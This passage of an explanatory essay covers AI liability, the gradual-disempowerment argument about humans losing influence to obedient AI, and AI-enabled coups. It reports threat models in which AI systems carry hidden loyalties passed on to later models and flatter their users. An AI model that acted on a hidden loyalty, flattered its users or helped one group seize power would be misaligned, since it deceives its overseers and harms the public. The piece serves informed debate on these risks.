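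Oversight rules can be unfair to employees in a similar way. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her in time. Prosecutors did not charge the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

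Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so the driver was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one and given that person the job of watching for rare failures, which Bainbridge had identified decades earlier as something people do badly. Uber had more influence over the risk than the driver did, though only she faced criminal charges.

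The remedy is to make each party liable in proportion to its influence. Developers should bear more of the cost when users cannot inspect or change a system, and an employer that gives an overseer 30 seconds per decision should not be able to pass the blame to that person. A law can do this without deciding whether AI is a tool.

If machines did every important task better than people, the overseer would have little influence left, and blaming her for a wrong approval would nearly always be unjust. The company would still have chosen to use the machine, and that choice could justify making the company pay. That justification is weaker if every competitor uses the same machines and refusing them would bankrupt the company.

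## Gradual disempowerment: obedient machines and a society that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that a whole society, not just a single company, could become unable to refuse the machines. This could happen without any machine rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. People would hand over one job after another to machines that do it better, until human decisions made little difference to how the economy, the state and culture develop.

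### How dependence protects people

The argument, which Kulveit and colleagues first released in January 2025, starts from why large institutions serve people. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, suing or taking their business elsewhere. Another is that institutions depend on people. A factory needs workers, an army needs soldiers and a religion needs believers, so an institution that treats people too badly loses people it needs. If machines could work, fight and persuade better than people, this dependence would end, even if every machine obeyed its user. Deliberate control would then weaken too, because a government can more easily ignore a court or an election when nobody can strike or mutiny in response.

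People influence what firms make mainly by earning and spending. If machines worked for less than it costs a person to live, most people would earn nothing, and firms would produce for whoever still had money. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that before workers compete with machines directly, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, work will drift away from human values while people are still doing part of it.

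A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and people have often gained rights when it needed them most. In 1918, near the end of a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. The war was only one cause, since the campaign for women's suffrage was already decades old.

Being needed does not guarantee influence, however. The plantations of the American South depended completely on enslaved people, who had no say because their owners could force them to work. People can also have influence without doing work that others need. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work but have a great deal of political power. The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, that being needed gives people bargaining power if they can organise and refuse to work. The example of retired people is less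 reassuring than it seems, because the officials and carers who look after them are working people who expect to grow old themselves.

Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Ideas have had to spread from person to person, so ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have almost none. If machines write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an idea could spread without benefiting the people who read it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought and a leading critic of the argument, accepts this part of it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

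Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. People who earn less give less to unions, newspapers and political parties. Automated firms then meet less opposition when they lobby for favourable laws, and people get used to machines making decisions, so the next transfer of power looks normal. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in this sequence, because culture is where people form the values by which they govern the economy and the state. The evidence is mixed on the paper's claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded public trust. When Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one for three months around the 2020 US election, the users' political attitudes barely changed.

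Davidson's more basic objection is that if the economy, the state and culture reinforce each other, and all three start out serving people reasonably well, they might just as easily help each other continue to do so. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to identify a steady pressure to replace people, which they attribute to competition, the same pressure that led companies to turn AI advisers into agents.

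### A state that lives on taxes from machines

Suppose a country raises 100 billion crowns a year, 80 billion from taxes on wages and 20 billion from taxes on automated firms. (The numbers are invented.) Over 20 years, machines take over most of the work. Revenue doubles to 200 billion, but only 10 billion of it comes from taxes on wages. The government uses part of the money to pay every adult a comfortable income. Every machine does what its owner wants, nobody has broken a law, and most people are better off.

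| Billion crowns a year | At the start | 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 80 | 10 |
| Taxes on automated firms | 20 | 190 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Wage taxes lost if all workers strike for three months | 20 (20%) | 2.5 (1.25%) |
| Taxes lost if the largest automated firm leaves | 4 (4%) | 40 (20%) |

After 20 years, a single firm can threaten the government with a loss that once required a three-month strike by the entire workforce. The workers' initial leverage was greater than the table shows, because a strike would also have shut down much of the rest of the economy.

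The government also has less reason to invest in its people. Suppose that at the start, spending 5 billion on schools eventually raised wages enough to bring in 6 billion in tax. Even a government that cared only about revenue would pay for the schools. If the return shrinks in line with taxes on wages, the same spending later brings in

6 × 10/80 = 0.75 billion

The schools then survive only if somebody in power wants them for another reason.

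Citizens could still withhold a few things. If they all refused to pay tax on their wages, the government would lose 5 per cent of its revenue. They could refuse to serve in the army or the police, but only where machines had not replaced them. A boycott could hurt a firm that sells to households, though not one that sells to the government or other firms. Even then, the households would mostly be withholding money that the government had given them. Citizens could also vote, and a government that respects elections would still fear losing one. But they would have to rely almost entirely on the vote for the influence that once also came from strikes, taxes and military service.

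*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a country like this with a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource and so depends less on its citizens' work. It argues for taxing AI soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. That supports the advice to legislate early, since rules that people win while they have leverage may last after they lose it. But Norway offers only limited reassurance, because it still needs its people to run the hospitals, the army and almost everything else.

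No large economy is close to where this example ends. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of federal revenue in 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and most of that came from people's pay.

### True of every machine and false of the whole

In the invented country, each machine does about as well on the four tests as a good tool can. Its owner sets its goal, audits its work, can replace it with a competitor's and pays for any damage. The economy as a whole does much worse on the same tests. Nobody chose to make wages almost disappear, and nobody is responsible for the machines' combined effect, because each owner is responsible only for their own machines. No firm can stop the process alone, since a firm that went back to human staff would go bankrupt while its competitors carried on.

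Gradual disempowerment challenges the tool claim even though the machines do only what their owners want, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which did something OpenAI had not wanted. Samuel's assurance that a machine has no will of its own could be completely true and still not protect people from losing their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing the means to correct results that nobody chose. A defender of the tool claim can fairly answer that nobody has ever controlled an economy as a whole, just as drivers who each steer their own car can end up in a traffic jam that none of them chose. The right comparison is therefore with today's economy, not with perfect control. But people today can still correct such results. Drivers who are tired of traffic can vote for a congestion charge, and the city has to take them seriously because it needs them to get to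 work.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which people are numerous and prosperous and still hold formal authority, but have lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. Humanity as a whole would then have only nominal control. The paper counts this loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

### Machines that people can switch off but not do without

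Suppose the invented country has an off switch for all its automated firms, and it always works. Using it at the start would cost the government a fifth of its revenue, and workers who still knew the jobs could take over much of the machines' work. Using it 20 years later would cost 95 per cent of revenue, along with the payments most people live on, and few people would remember how to do the work. At some point in between, no government could afford to use the switch, even though no machine had ever resisted. GideonF (2025) similarly argues in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that being able to shut systems down does not guarantee that people can recover their influence.

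People could still stop one machine at a time. A hospital that distrusts its diagnostic system can buy another company's, much as shareholders can dismiss a manager but still need someone to run the company. Competition between suppliers helps people control each machine but leaves them just as dependent on machines in general. Governments could also change course without stopping any machines, for instance by raising taxes on automated firms. That would cost far less than closing the firms, but the largest one could respond by threatening to leave.

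A country could try to stay able to stop using AI without too much harm. It might require some hospitals, farms and power stations to be able to run without AI, and pay people to practise the work. But this costs money every year, while the benefit comes only in an emergency that may never happen. If rival countries don't spend this money, they will grow faster.

### Property, votes and good advice

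Davidson doubts that people would lose economic power along with their wages. People own the companies, so if machines earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If machines did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. A state could also give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't depend on a new government decision every year.

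In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit answered that property and taxes work only if the state enforces them, so people would depend on the state more than before. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do today, when all property already depends on the state. Another commenter gave the best reply, that somebody who loses their savings but can still work does not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. Wages are a kind of insurance against the state breaking its promises. Davidson's scheme for giving people capital makes the promise harder to break by accident, but gives them nothing to fall back on if a government takes the capital.

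Income can also belong to people in name only. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name, although kings no longer have any real say in how to spend it. Another commenter objected that kings fought to keep that power. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is poor evidence that people lose power without a fight.

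Some lawyers are already considering how much property machines should control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI agents would run and people would own. In response to the worry about gradual disempowerment, it argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that human owners won't be inclined to let an AI spend a company's assets on its own whims. This is reasonable as long as owners can tell whether the AI is investing for the company or spending for its own ends, which is hard to judge from profits alone.

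Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. *All Watched Over* (2026) associates this idea with a benevolent dictator. People in such an economy could be rich, but they would have little bargaining power if the distribution changed.

AI could also give citizens more power. A program that read every public contract could find corruption that no newspaper has the staff to look for, and Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. He also expects truthful AI advisers to warn leaders of trouble and help them reach agreements. Someone replied by asking why leaders so often listen to bad advisers now. Davidson imagined how good advice might disappear. People would prefer AI that flatters them, companies would stop selling systems whose answers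 made the companies look bad, and eventually their own staff would have no honest system to consult. He found this story more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, because employees would have strong reasons to want the truth.

The same disagreement appears in the debate about culture. Davidson argues that people with money will decide what culture gets made, because they buy it. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want to buy, and that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can influence the very rich. A commenter countered that machines may become so good at holding attention that extra spending hardly helps. Groups that favoured human control could then compete with 1 per cent of the funding, provided that readers preferred their message. But readers could still prefer a message that harms them.

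### Whether the machines have to be misaligned after all

Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of the argument either involve misaligned AI or leave some people in charge. He finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power to machines that served them well. They could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and they would be few enough to make a deal with each other. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

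Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. He agrees that the argument would fail if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. The claim that AI systems are tools requires alignment only in Kulveit's sense, because a tool serves whoever uses it. But Davidson says he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment even if systems were aligned only in that sense, so the dispute is not just about the definition.

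The remaining question is whether powerful people would act in time. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover. Once some leaders accept such deals, the others have to compete with them. This could happen without misaligned AI if leaders care little about what happens afterwards. The argument is less persuasive if leaders expect, as Davidson does, that medicine will keep them alive for much longer.

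Davidson also thinks people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Slow adoption would give them more time to respond. However, in the invented country, incomes rise throughout the 20 years in which citizens lose their leverage, so anyone judging by living standards would not notice the problem until it was hard to fix.

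Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist much earlier. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, both describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to new technology. He expects political movements, counter-movements and different choices in different countries. The expectation of very advanced AI could set off a major social conflict before the AI exists.

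This is a strong criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a weaker criticism of it as a warning, since a warning is supposed to provoke opposition. Whether opposition succeeds also depends on when it comes. A general strike in the invented country's second year would frighten any government, but one in its twentieth might pass almost unnoticed. Jedlička claims only that the future could unfold in more ways than these scenarios allow, not that conflict would necessarily turn out well.

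The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is far more pessimistic than Kulveit's critics. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects gradual disempowerment by default if nothing worse happens first, and thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long. But losing influence doesn't by itself lead to extinction. Davidson argues that an economy rich enough to replace human work could keep everyone alive very cheaply. People would then be safe only as long as whoever controlled the economy was willing to pay, though even slight concern for them might be enough.

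### Perfect tools of a few people

Davidson is more worried that a few people will keep control of the machines and use them against everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet officials sent troops into Moscow, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Someone with an army of obedient machines would not need human soldiers to cooperate.

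Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government or the army later uses, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to the next generation of AI they help build. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and gain a decisive advantage in strategy, hacking and weapons design.

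The tool claim would be true for the leader of such a coup, since "the people who use it" can mean one man as well as a whole society. He would set the machines' goals and could change them whenever he liked, and the machines would do nothing he didn't want. Everyone else would have lost control, including any ability to hold him accountable for the result.

Economic change could lead to a similar concentration of power without a coup. Davidson finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing when it leaves the owners of capital and AI companies in charge. In the invented country, the owners of the largest firm can get a law changed by threatening to leave, without using soldiers.

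A coup would also be risky for its leader. If his machines outperformed people at every important task, he would have trouble checking whether they were loyal, and he would have removed the people who might have helped him check. Other groups may have capable machines too, which would make a quick victory less likely.

In comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit describes a related dilemma for any government that uses AI widely. If its AI systems serve the state as an institution, the politicians may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship. He expects citizens and the state itself to fight the second outcome.

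Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, outside experts to search for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable systems. A machine that refuses an unlawful order is a worse tool for whoever gave the order, but it protects everyone else. It could refuse to fire on protesters and still let people switch it off. But a president who alone controlled the switch could turn off every system that refused and keep the ones that obeyed, so that power has to be divided as well.
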